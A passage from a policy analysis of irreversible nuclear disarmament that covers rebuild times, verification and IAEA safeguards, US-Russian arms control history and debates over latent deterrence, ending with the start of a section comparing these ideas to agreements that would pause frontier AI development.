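Verification can also lengthen the rebuild time. Muti, Christopher and Stott of VERTIC point out in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that a state avoiding inspectors may have to build hidden plants and buy equipment through illicit networks, which takes time and money. However, the slower route may still give other governments less warning. Suppose a state could rebuild openly in two years and satellites would reveal the work after two months, leaving other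 governments 22 months to respond. Rebuilding in secret might take five years, but if nobody noticed for the first four, they would have only 12 months. Governments therefore need to estimate the warning time for the secret route as well as the fastest one.

Muti and colleagues argue that a government will want to keep some capacity to rebuild its weapons quickly if it doubts that verification would catch a cheating rival in time. Keeping that capacity gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

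### Work that runs in parallel

Mayhew and colleagues estimated that a state would need several years to replace its pit plants and about five years to replace its military enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors. A government in a hurry would rebuild everything at once, so the two periods would overlap.

A project's critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) analyses the critical path of an imaginary country making its first weapons in secret, using about 200 tasks and 600 rules about their order. One necessary purchase was off the critical path and could arrive up to 24 weeks late without delaying the finish. Doubling the country's money, labour and other resources shortened the project by less than a quarter, from 338 weeks to 260. A former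 nuclear-weapon state would know far more at the start, so these durations would not apply to it, but its project would still have a critical path.

Suppose a disarmed state faces the following tasks, with invented durations.

| Task | Duration | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Build an enrichment plant and make the material | 60 months | At once |
| Rebuild a pit workshop | 24 months | At once |
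| Recruit and train designers | 18 months | At once |
| Make the pits and assemble the weapons | 6 months | After the other three tasks |

The state needs 66 months, 60 for the material and 6 for the final work. If a treaty doubled the time needed to rebuild the pit workshop to 48 months, the state would still need 66 months, because the material would still take 60. If the treaty instead added 12 months to the enrichment work, the total would rise to 78.

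The tougher rules for the workshop would still be useful if the state had hidden enough HEU for its weapons. It could then skip the enrichment work, and the workshop would be the longest task. The state would need 54 months under the tougher rules but only 30 without them.

The same reasoning weakens an example from Muti and colleagues. They suggest that storing HEU under seal in its own country, which is easy to undo, could still be part of a highly irreversible programme if the state also cut back its centrifuge plants and removed its workshops for uranium metal. But a state with weapons-grade HEU in store does not need centrifuges. Its rebuild time would depend mainly on the metal workshops, and dismantling centrifuges would lengthen it only if the stored uranium was well below weapons grade.

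Negotiators can win only a limited number of concessions, so they must choose which tasks are most worth lengthening. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) studied a similar problem in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, in which an opponent with a limited budget chooses which parts of a weapons programme to delay. Negotiators' job is harder in one respect, because they must guess which tasks a future government would find slowest.

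### The chance that somebody notices

Muti and colleagues note that a state is more likely to give itself away early if it has to reverse several disarmament measures, even if each one is fairly easy to reverse. Having more to rebuild therefore also helps with detection, even when the state does the work in parallel.

Suppose rearming takes five steps and inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they miss all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so they have about an 83% chance of noticing at least one. But they may notice too late for other governments to respond. If the steps follow one another, each takes a year, and other governments need two years to respond, inspectors have to notice one of the first three steps by the end of the third year. Their chance of doing that is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%.

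These figures assume that the chance of noticing one step does not depend on whether the others are noticed. That is unlikely, because one government would be hiding all of them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might conceal a diversion, including tampering with cameras, falsifying records, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, and obstructing inspectors. One set of false records could hide several steps, and a general restriction on access would affect every site.

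Suppose the state's secrecy is equally likely to be good, leaving inspectors a 5% chance of noticing each of the five steps, or poor, leaving them a 55% chance. The average is still 30% a step, but the chance of noticing at least one is about 60%, because good secrecy usually hides all five. It would be 83% if each step had an independent 30% chance of being noticed. If secrecy hid either every step or none, with the same average, it would be only 30%.

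One suspicious purchase would also lead inspectors to look harder at everything else the state was doing. That might not make the first sighting any earlier, but it should make it quicker to confirm. Confirmation matters because many of the signs have innocent explanations. A new centrifuge hall, for example, might be for making reactor fuel. Muti and colleagues expect governments to draw their own conclusions whatever an international body reports, especially if they feel threatened.

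### What inspectors need at each stage

Muti and colleagues divide disarmament into an initiation phase, a draw-down phase and a disarmed end state.

During initiation, a state decides to disarm, probably joins an agreement, and declares its weapons, material and plants. Inspectors need to check that the declaration is complete. They also need a baseline, a detailed picture of what the state has and how its plants have operated. Old plants have untidy records, and without a baseline, inspectors will struggle to distinguish ordinary discrepancies from signs of concealment.

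The draw-down may last many years, as the state dismantles weapons, disposes of material, decommissions plants and deals with the knowledge its specialists hold. Muti and colleagues want governments to plan this work so that rebuilding would take a long time, and to design inspections that detect the earliest moves to reverse it. Noticing a reversal in time is hardest at the beginning, when the state still has most of its pits and factories and could rearm in days or months.

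Inspections have to continue indefinitely after the weapons are gone. They would probably resemble today's safeguards, but Muti and colleagues suggest concentrating them on whatever the state found easiest to keep. If a country gave up its plutonium but kept centrifuges for its power industry, inspectors should spend most of their effort on the centrifuges. This makes up for some of the compromises in a treaty, but it relies on prompt detection where the state could rebuild fastest.

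Weapons laboratories develop much of the equipment for verifying disarmament, and their staff understand best what a secret weapons programme would look like. If a disarmed state keeps these experts to help inspectors, it also keeps some of the skills it would need to rearm. Muti and colleagues think separating verification skills from weapons skills will be a significant challenge, and they do not offer a solution.

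### Counting the material

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Under the agency's traditional criteria, the quantity part of its goal for a plant is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period and that the plant did not produce undeclared weapons-usable material. The timeliness part is to check often enough to conclude that nobody abruptly removed a significant quantity during the year.

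According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, IAEA guidance has been that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into finished metal weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU that is already metal, one to three weeks for oxides and other unirradiated compounds, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for LEU.

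These estimates assume that the state already has the necessary workshops, has tested its processes and has made all the non-nuclear parts. This is a cautious assumption for most non-nuclear-weapon states, but it could be close to the truth for a state that had recently disarmed. An inspector who visited a store of plutonium metal once a month might not discover that it was empty until after the new parts were finished. Disposing of the metal would help much more than more frequent visits, because no government could organise a response in ten days.

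The quantity goal is hard to meet in a former nuclear-weapon state because its stocks are so large. A 1% error by inspectors or the state's own accountants leaves more material unaccounted for when the original stock is larger. The stocks below are assumed but realistic in size, since the 34 tonnes of plutonium that the United States and Russia each undertook to dispose of were only surplus.

| Assumed stock | 1% error | Significant quantities |
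|---|---|---|
| 100 kg of plutonium | 1 kg | About an eighth of one |
| 10 tonnes of plutonium | 100 kg | 12 |
| 100 tonnes of plutonium | 1 tonne | 125 |
| 500 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU | 5 tonnes | 200 |

A 1% accounting error matters little in a small research programme, but in a stock of 100 tonnes of plutonium it could hide enough material for an arsenal larger than most countries have ever possessed.

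Inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it is larger than their typical error. If they estimate a 100-tonne stock with a standard error of 1 tonne and accept a false alarm one time in twenty, they should raise the alarm when the apparent shortfall exceeds 1.65 tonnes. A real loss would have to be about 3.3 tonnes, or some 410 significant quantities, to set off that alarm 95% of the time. Detecting the loss of a single significant quantity with the same reliability would require a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.0024% of the stock.

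The worst uncertainty is about past production. Inspectors cannot remeasure how much plutonium a reactor made in the 1960s, so they would have to compare old operating records with the plutonium that remains. Some of the difference would have ordinary causes. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and equipment, and operators may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant. Some went into waste that nobody measured well. A shortfall of a tonne could therefore reflect a hidden store, plutonium in old pipework or an error in a reactor's logbook.

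Known material is easier to track afterwards. If the state seals its plutonium in numbered containers, inspectors can count the containers and check the seals, and the 1% error no longer accumulates. Bulk plants, which handle powders and liquids, are still harder to monitor, but a disarmed state might have few of them.

A single significant quantity is a reasonable detection goal for sealed stores but not for decades of past production. Relaxing the goal would be uncomfortable, because one hidden weapon would matter more in a world without any than it does now. It is probably better to keep the goal for new diversions and state openly that the starting figure is uncertain by hundreds of weapons' worth of material. Other governments would then have to assume that a hidden stock might exist, and plan their response around how quickly a state could rebuild weapons without making new material.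 That strengthens the case for eliminating pit workshops, which would add little delay if the declaration were complete.

### Who would do the checking

The IAEA has the most experience of accounting for nuclear material, and specialists have discussed what it could do in disarmed states at several meetings. At a VERTIC workshop in London in February 2023, experts discussed what verification should cover, when it should begin, and what would follow if a state broke a disarmament treaty, according to the *Workshop Report* (2024). They also considered whether current tools would be useful, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than basic safeguards do.

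Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, who led the workshop, gives his own views in *Irreversible Disarmament and Verification* (2024) and, more informally, in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) on Arms Control Wonk. He thinks the IAEA would have fewer difficulties the later it became involved. Early on, it would have to deal with secret weapons material at secret sites, but by the end state its work would resemble routine safeguards. Governments could set up a separate body to account for everything at the start and remove or mask the secret features before the IAEA took over.

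Using a separate body would protect secrets, but the agency would inherit that body's baseline. Muti and colleagues consider the initiation phase the most important time to gather this knowledge, but Hibbs expects the agency to have the most trouble gaining access then. Unless non-nuclear-weapon states helped run the separate body, they would have to trust figures that the nuclear-weapon states had largely checked among themselves.

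Accounting is also harder when the material is classified. An information barrier of the kind planned for the Trilateral Initiative can confirm that a container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium, but not how much more. Suppose a state stores 1,000 containers with 5 kg in each, and the test is set at 4 kg. The state could take a kilogram out of every container and still pass, which would give it a tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities. Inspectors can guard against this by sealing the containers before the state can tamper with them, or the state can recast the material into unclassified shapes and let the inspectors weigh it.

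In April 2024 the Vienna Center and VeSPoTec, a German research consortium, brought together current and former safeguards officials for a mock negotiation over an imaginary former nuclear-armed state accused of rebuilding its weapons. *Nuclear Safeguards and Irreversibility* (Bandarra and Mayhew, 2024) reports that the participants agreed "100 percent verification" is impossible, particularly in countries with large nuclear programmes. They also thought the IAEA was unlikely to be able to confirm, in the near or medium term, that a disarmed state's declaration was complete.

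Even ordinary countries can wait a long time for that assurance. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, but the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them. It was still checking most of the others for undeclared material.

Bandarra, Mayhew and Göttsche (2024) expect the IAEA to play a key role, most likely after disarmament, in checking that states do not reverse it, according to the Vienna Center's summary of their article, *The IAEA and Irreversibility*. They want the agency and its members to work out what would give "sufficient confidence" and to compare it with the cost. This is a more realistic standard than completeness, but a government cannot say whether it has enough confidence until it knows how many hidden weapons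 it is trying to rule out, since ten would require a different response from four hundred.

Mayhew and colleagues report that IAEA members disagree about whether the agency should help verify disarmament at all, although it has worked on the disarmament of Iraq and, after the fact, South Africa. Its statute lets it apply safeguards when the parties to an agreement ask it to. Supporters can also cite action 17 of the 2010 NPT plan, which, as Mayhew (2025) quotes it, places verification of surplus material "within the context of the IAEA". Every party to the treaty accepted those words, but they cover only the material that nuclear-weapon states choose to declare surplus and do not authorise anyone to search for a secret weapons workshop.

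Hibbs thinks disarmament inspectors would need to do that kind of searching. Ordinary safeguards follow nuclear material, but inspectors looking for a return to weapons would also have to watch work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb. They would need access to sensitive defence information. Some of the agency's members would not want it to have that information, and some nuclear-weapon states would not want to provide it.

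The IAEA's existing arrangements with the nuclear-weapon states are a weak foundation. When the agency analyses how these states might divert material, it has to allow for the possibility that they will withdraw it from safeguards without notice. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency's report for 2022 indicated that some of them had withdrawn material. Safeguards under the NPT are not permanent either, because the agency loses its authority to verify compliance in a state that leaves the treaty. The departure would itself be a warning, but inspectors could no longer see what happened next, so a disarmament treaty would need inspections that continue after a state withdraws.

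Funding would be a problem for the agency even if it took no part in disarmament. Hibbs thinks developing countries may insist that the former nuclear-weapon states accept the same safeguards as everyone else, which could add about 300 power reactors to the agency's workload, more than doubling the number it now inspects. Participants in the 2024 workshop suggested a larger regular budget, a special fund, or contributions under a particular agreement, as with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They also worried that the agency might end up with separate inspectors for former nuclear-armed states and for everyone else.

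Hibbs wants every disarming state to meet the same requirements, with no choice about how intrusive its inspections are. He also warns that non-nuclear-weapon states may object if disarmed states face a lower standard than they do. They would have good reason to object, because for years after the last warhead was gone, the agency would be least able to confirm the declarations of the states with the most experience making weapons.

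## Is it wise to insist that reductions be irreversible?

Making a reduction hard to undo costs money, requires intrusive inspection and leaves a government with less to fall back on if relations worsen. The United States and Russia have the longest experience of deciding when irreversibility is worth these drawbacks. Nearly all their agreements have now ended, so we can see what outlasted them.

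### Missiles, bombers and unverified promises

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited missile sites and kept a permanent watch outside assembly plants, but their right to inspect expired ten years after the destruction ended. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox*, by Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams, by 2008 Russia was testing missiles that the United States thought broke the treaty. The most important was the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia replied that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles too. The United States withdrew in 2019.

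The 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty were not rebuilt, but the United States and Russia later built others of the same kind. The treaty had not covered missiles on ships and aircraft, so both countries still had the designers, factories and guidance systems they needed. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a version of its naval Tomahawk missile from a launcher on land. It has since sent launchers of this kind to the Philippines, and in 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine. Destroying the missiles had therefore done little to lengthen the time needed to build new ones. The political consequences of breaking the treaty probably did more to keep both countries from deploying such missiles for two decades.

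Under the START treaties, which limited long-range weapons, a country could take a bomber off its nuclear total by converting it to carry only conventional weapons, which is much cheaper than scrapping it. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but never put into effect, would have let each side move up to 100 bombers to conventional roles and later move them back. Under New START, the 2010 treaty, the United States converted 41 B-52 bombers, mostly by removing or blocking the electrical equipment that arms a nuclear weapon. Russia refused to accept that these bombers had permanently lost their nuclear role, while American officials said they had followed the agreed procedures. In 2024 members of Congress proposed restoring the bombers' nuclear equipment once the treaty expired, which suggests that Russia's objection had some merit.

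The boldest cuts were made without a treaty. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take many others off ships. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery, remove short-range weapons from some naval forces and store air-defence warheads separately. The INF Treaty, by comparison, took six years to negotiate. Neither president offered inspections. Rodgers and Williams say the initiatives reduced nuclear risks immediately and that both sides observed them for decades, but the State Department has since judged Russia's forces "inconsistent" with its promises. Because nobody had checked what Russia did, nobody outside the country could say exactly when the inconsistency began.

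### After New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, but a bomber can carry 16 to 20, according to Rodgers and Williams. A country with 50 bombers could therefore report 50 warheads for them while loading as many as 1,000.

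The treaty's inspections ended before its limits did. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* describes how the two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia also suspended its data exchanges, while promising to stay within the limits. The United States then had to estimate Russian numbers from its own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the American finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Inspectors could have counted the warheads on a sample of missiles, which satellites cannot do because the nose cones hide them.

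In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. But the United States never responded, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

It is unclear whether the limits survive informally. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow would keep to the limits as long as it saw Washington doing so too (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Six days later Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said of any informal deal, "I know of no such agreement", according to RFE/RL's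 *New START*. Either government can now abandon the old limits without breaking a legal commitment.

In November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the meeting produced a pledge to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but no agreement on arms control. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and Beijing wants the other two to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits. If Washington and Moscow agreed, China would have a strong interest in how easily they could reverse those cuts.

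### The irreversibility paradox

Rodgers and Williams offer a reason why governments keep their options open even when they want lasting cuts. A government wants its rival's reductions to be permanent, but it does not know what weapons it will need in twenty years. Measures that bind the rival usually bind the government too, so it asks for both strict terms and a way out. Rodgers and Williams call this the irreversibility paradox. They model it on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found a similar conflict over inspections. A government needs enough openness to catch cheating, but too much can show its rival where to attack.

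Nearly every arms control treaty has a withdrawal clause that lets a party leave if "extraordinary events" have put its "supreme interests" at risk. During the INF talks, Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged Ronald Reagan to insist on such a clause because the Soviet Union had more tanks and the United States might need its missiles again. The United States used such clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, announcing its withdrawal in 2001, and later the INF Treaty. North Korea cited the NPT's clause when it left that treaty.

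Rodgers and Williams studied six agreements and concluded that the more flexible ones last longer, because governments can get them approved at home and adapt to change. The evidence for this is mixed.

| Agreement | How flexible it was | How long it lasted | What became of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Withdrawal clause, no end date, strict inspections at first | 31 years | Old missiles destroyed, new ones built |
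| New START | Withdrawal clause, end date, free choice of forces under the limits | 15 years | No legal limits remain |
| 1991 initiatives | No legal obligation or inspections | Decades, at least in part | Russia's are in doubt |
| Plutonium agreement of 2000 | Approval needed to change the disposal method | Suspended after 16 years | Most of the plutonium remains |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran kept enrichment, under limits and inspections | The United States left after three years | Iran exceeded the limits |
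| Biological Weapons Convention | Withdrawal clause, no inspections | In force since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly kept its weapons programme |

The INF Treaty was stricter than New START and lasted twice as long. Most of these agreements had a withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why some survived and others did not. Rodgers and Williams judge that only the Biological Weapons Convention is still working, but the Soviet Union broke it from the beginning. A treaty without inspections can last a long time partly because it is easy to violate secretly. The plutonium agreement fits their argument better, since its rule about changing methods gave Russia a legal complaint when American costs rose. Rodgers and Williams describe the six cases as a first attempt and chose them for variety, so the sample could not settle the question.

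The test also depends on whether the agreement or the cuts are supposed to last, since cuts can survive an agreement's collapse and a party can rebuild while a treaty remains in force. Rodgers and Williams recognise this difference and recommend that later studies take it into account. The difference matters a great deal for the Russian uranium sale, which is not among their six cases. No withdrawal clause could have recovered uranium that American reactors had already burned, and the sale ended because the two countries had completed it.

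Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Rodgers and Williams that agreements on weapons material have tended to work because neither side needs the capacity to make more. He thinks the legal terms and inspections matter much less. If he is right, the paradox is mainly useful for predicting which reductions governments will make irreversible. They will accept permanent limits on what they no longer want and ask for a way out of limits on everything else.

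### The case for keeping a way back

Christopher Ford, the former American arms control official who doubts that disarmed states could deter one another, has made the most direct attack on the principle. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, calls irreversibility in the strict sense "simply a fiction", because the knowledge of how to build the weapons remains. He accepts that it makes sense to ask how slow or expensive rearmament would be, but thinks the word "irreversibility" does not allow for degrees. This is a fair criticism of the word, but it has less force against the specialists and governments who already treat irreversibility as a spectrum.

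Ford's deeper objection is that permanent disarmament might not be desirable. States acquire nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, and he cites the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 would not rule out their use when a state's survival was at stake. He says that renouncing rearmament while such threats remain possible would be "a sort of madness". He argues that disarmament should make people safer, and that a promise that leaves a country defenceless against a conqueror would not.

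Ford also argues that being able to reverse cuts has helped to bring them about. When the United States dismantled thousands of warheads after the Cold War, it kept a smaller reserve in storage that it could put back on missiles. William Perry, the defence secretary, described the policy in 1994 as showing leadership while "hedging against an uncertain future". Ford thinks that without this insurance the country would have cut its deployed weapons much more slowly and might have stopped much sooner. This can't be checked, but it is plausible, since the reserve would have made the cuts easier to accept for the military officers who had to approve them.

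Ford's last claim is weaker. He fears that the United States shrank its warhead factories so far that Russia and China now feel free to build up, knowing that it would struggle to compete. The cuts may have encouraged them, but both countries have other reasons to build up, including American missile defences, and the United States still has thousands of warheads. The state of its factories is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

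To illustrate the insurance argument, suppose two rivals each have 1,500 deployed warheads and agree to cut to 1,000. If both store the other 500 and one later returns them to its missiles, its rival can do the same within months. If instead both agree to destroy the 500 but one hides them, its rival would have only 1,000 warheads against 1,500 until it could make 500 more. At 80 plutonium pits a year, the rate the United States hopes to reach, that would take over six years.

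The stored warheads protect against cheating, but they also make it easier. If inspectors could confirm that both sides had destroyed their 500, a side that cheated would have to build new ones and would need those six years too. A reserve is therefore most useful where inspectors cannot verify destruction well, as with warhead stocks.

John Gower, a retired British admiral, and Christine Parthemore, of the Council on Strategic Risks, object on different grounds. Mayhew and colleagues quote them as arguing that the principle "restricts progress to what can be agreed by the P5", the five nuclear-weapon states. Cuts that are hard to undo usually need detailed verification, which the five would have to negotiate with each other. While they negotiate, no government takes the simpler steps it could take alone.

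The 1991 initiatives are good evidence for this, since two presidents acted within days by not waiting for a treaty. But France also acted alone when it closed its weapons-material plants, and those would be slow and costly to replace. The objection is strongest for weapons that a government will give up only if its rivals do too, and weaker for surplus plants and material, which a government can dispose of without anyone's consent.

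Johann Kellerman doubts that a shared definition is worth searching for, but he does not reject the principle of irreversibility. In the paper that raises these doubts, as summarized by Mayhew and colleagues, he says that irreversibility, verification and transparency together should produce confidence that a disarmament regime is "robust, goal-oriented, and effective". Diplomats and experts who support the principle share some of his concern. Wilton Park's *Moving forward on Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) warns against letting irreversibility become an obstacle to disarmament, since critics could cite bad relations or imperfect verification as reasons to wait. Participants proposed treating it as a process that governments would keep updating. This would avoid making it a precondition, but would also make it hard to tell when a government had fallen short.

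### Could the ability to rebuild keep the peace?

Some supporters of disarmament have wanted states to keep the ability to rearm. Ford points to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Under the plan, if one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs, and that prospect would discourage any country from seizing its plants first.

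Jonathan Schell, an American writer, developed the idea usually called weaponless or latent deterrence in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that the nuclear powers abolish their weapons and openly keep the capacity to rebuild them. A government thinking of cheating would know that its rivals would rearm too, so it would gain little.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought a world without nuclear weapons would be dangerous. In a 2009 essay he imagined about a dozen countries with plans to rebuild weapons at very short notice and to attack each other's nuclear sites first. Any serious crisis could set off a race to rebuild, because whoever finished first could threaten or attack the others. Today a country with submarines at sea can wait out a crisis, since nobody can destroy all its weapons in one attack, but a country that had only the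 means to build weapons might feel it could not wait.

Schell and Schelling make different assumptions about rebuild times. Suppose State A secretly starts rebuilding and State B starts as soon as it notices. The period in which only A has weapons is

A's lead = B's detection delay + B's rebuild time − A's rebuild time

| A's rebuild time | B's rebuild time | B notices after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
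| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 24 months | 24 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 36 months | 4 months | 28 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 4 months | None; B finishes 8 months earlier |

When the two rebuild times are equal, A's lead is the time B takes to notice, however long rebuilding takes. Schell's deterrence therefore depends on roughly equal capabilities and prompt detection. In the third case, A has kept an enrichment plant that B gave up, so B's threat to rebuild does very little to deter A. Schell's deterrence also requires B's factories to survive A's lead. If A can destroy them with its first few weapons, even a one-month lead may be enough. Schell proposed allowing defences against nuclear attack, partly to prevent a small illegal arsenal from being decisive.

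Schelling's race to rearm is most likely when rebuild times are short. If rebuilding takes two months, and B suspects A of rearming during a month-long crisis but waits until the crisis ends for proof, A may by then be halfway to a weapon. If rebuilding takes two years, B could spend the same month investigating and fall only a month behind. Long rebuild times make a short crisis safer. They help less in a long war, since the Manhattan Project took less time than the war it was meant to win. They also make B's threat to rearm less frightening, because A might conquer B before the weapons were ready.

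A simple game shows how much a government must trust its rival before staying unarmed is the better choice. Give each of two states, A and B, 4 points if both stay unarmed, 3 if it rearms alone, 2 if both rearm, and 0 if the other rearms alone. If A believes B will stay unarmed with probability p, then staying unarmed is worth 4p to A, and rearming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Staying unarmed is better only if p is above two thirds. Now suppose A could catch up quickly, so that being left behind scores 1 instead of 0. Staying unarmed is then worth 4p + (1 − p), which is better if p is above one half.

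Schell in effect claims that latent capability reduces how much trust governments need, and Schelling that a crisis destroys trust faster than the capability can make up for it. If a crisis cut A's confidence in B from 90% to 60%, A would stay unarmed if it could catch up quickly, but would rearm if it could not. This outcome depends on the scores, which are invented. If A expected B to bomb A's workshops, being left behind would score 0 again, and the advantage Schell claims for latent capability would disappear.

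Rodgers and Williams summarise earlier work that is similarly divided. Latent capability could reassure governments enough to disarm and could deter them from cheating, but it might become destabilising over time. Ford agrees with Schelling that weaponless deterrence is probably unworkable, so his defence of reversibility is strongest while countries still have large arsenals. In a world without nuclear weapons, he would have to explain why keeping the ability to rearm would be safer than the weaponless deterrence he rejects.

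### How a reserve looks to a rival

Ford describes the American reserve as insurance, but a Russian planner sees warheads that could be back on missiles before Russia had time to respond. Americans see Russia's reserve the same way. Two days before New START expired, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated it, warned senators about "a rapid Russian upload campaign", meaning the return of stored warheads to missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. She thought the United States would be worse off if it had to deal with that and China's growing arsenal at the same time.

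If each side has 1,000 warheads deployed and 1,500 in storage, a cautious planner on the other side prepares for 2,500. The cut then brings much less reassurance than it should have, and the planner may recommend a larger reserve. This fits Muti and colleagues' argument that hedging by one state gives its rivals a reason to hedge. Inspections can strengthen or weaken that incentive, depending on what they count. New START's inspectors counted only deployed warheads, so neither side ever had a verified figure for the other's reserve.

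Monitored storage would reduce the danger of leaving warheads in storage. If foreign inspectors had seals on the stores, a government could still take its warheads back, but its rival would know at once. The two countries could also agree to hold equal reserves that shrink on a timetable. Each would still have warheads to fall back on and could see how many the other had. Russia's secrecy about its warhead stores makes this hard to arrange, although it would be a smaller concession than destroying every stored warhead.

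### Politics and hardware

Finally, Ford argues that governments disarm for good when their security changes, and that inspections and treaty terms matter much less. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear programmes after military rule gave way to democracy. South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid ended and the Communist threat that had worried its government faded. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory when Russia was weak and other powers offered them assurances. Rodgers and Williams likewise call irreversibility "above all, a political exercise".

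South Africa's case supports this view especially strongly. It kept much of its weapons uranium, under IAEA safeguards, so it lacks one of the main physical barriers to rearming, yet it has shown no interest in rearming for more than thirty years. But Argentina and Brazil had never built a weapon, so they had little to reverse, and none of these countries has faced pressure to rearm comparable to Ukraine's.

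Ukraine's political situation changed after it disarmed. Russia, one of the countries that had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a larger scale in 2022. A Ukrainian government that wanted nuclear weapons could not build an arsenal quickly, because it would have no warheads, weapons-grade material or enrichment plant to start from. Legal commitments and the need for Western support also help keep Ukraine non-nuclear. Ford could reply that Ukraine shows what a country risks by making disarmament hard to reverse.

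Physical barriers are therefore most useful when political conditions deteriorate, but governments are most willing to build them when conditions are good. This is a reason to insist on irreversibility early for surplus material and idle plants, which governments can give up without weakening their current forces. The Russian uranium sale began in 1993 and finished in 2013, a few months before the seizure of Crimea. The plutonium agreement needed more money and time, and relations broke down before either country had disposed of its 34 tonnes. For deployed warheads, however, insisting on destruction from the start may prevent a reduction that would be possible with monitored storage.

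## Which parts of a frontier AI programme could be made hard to rebuild?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, report that on 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. If governments agreed to cut back frontier AI development, each would want to know how easily the others could start again, as in nuclear disarmament.

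The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses Plan A as a test case for how long a pause could hold.

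Hardly any of this work uses "irreversibility" as nuclear diplomats do. Baker (2023) concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. But he was writing about verification, and a cut that is easy to verify can also be easy to undo. Scher and colleagues use "irreversible" for the catastrophe they fear, and discuss the strength of the halt in terms of breakout time, the time between starting an attempt to create superintelligence and succeeding.

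Breakout time in AI resembles rebuild time in nuclear disarmament, but a disarmed state would be rebuilding weapons it once had. A government that left an AI agreement would have to recover whatever it had given up and then build something more advanced than anyone had built before. Most of the comparisons between AI and nuclear components below are inferences from the two records, because only a few appear in the published proposals.

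### Chips and the factories that make them

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, 100,000 would have cost about $3 billion.

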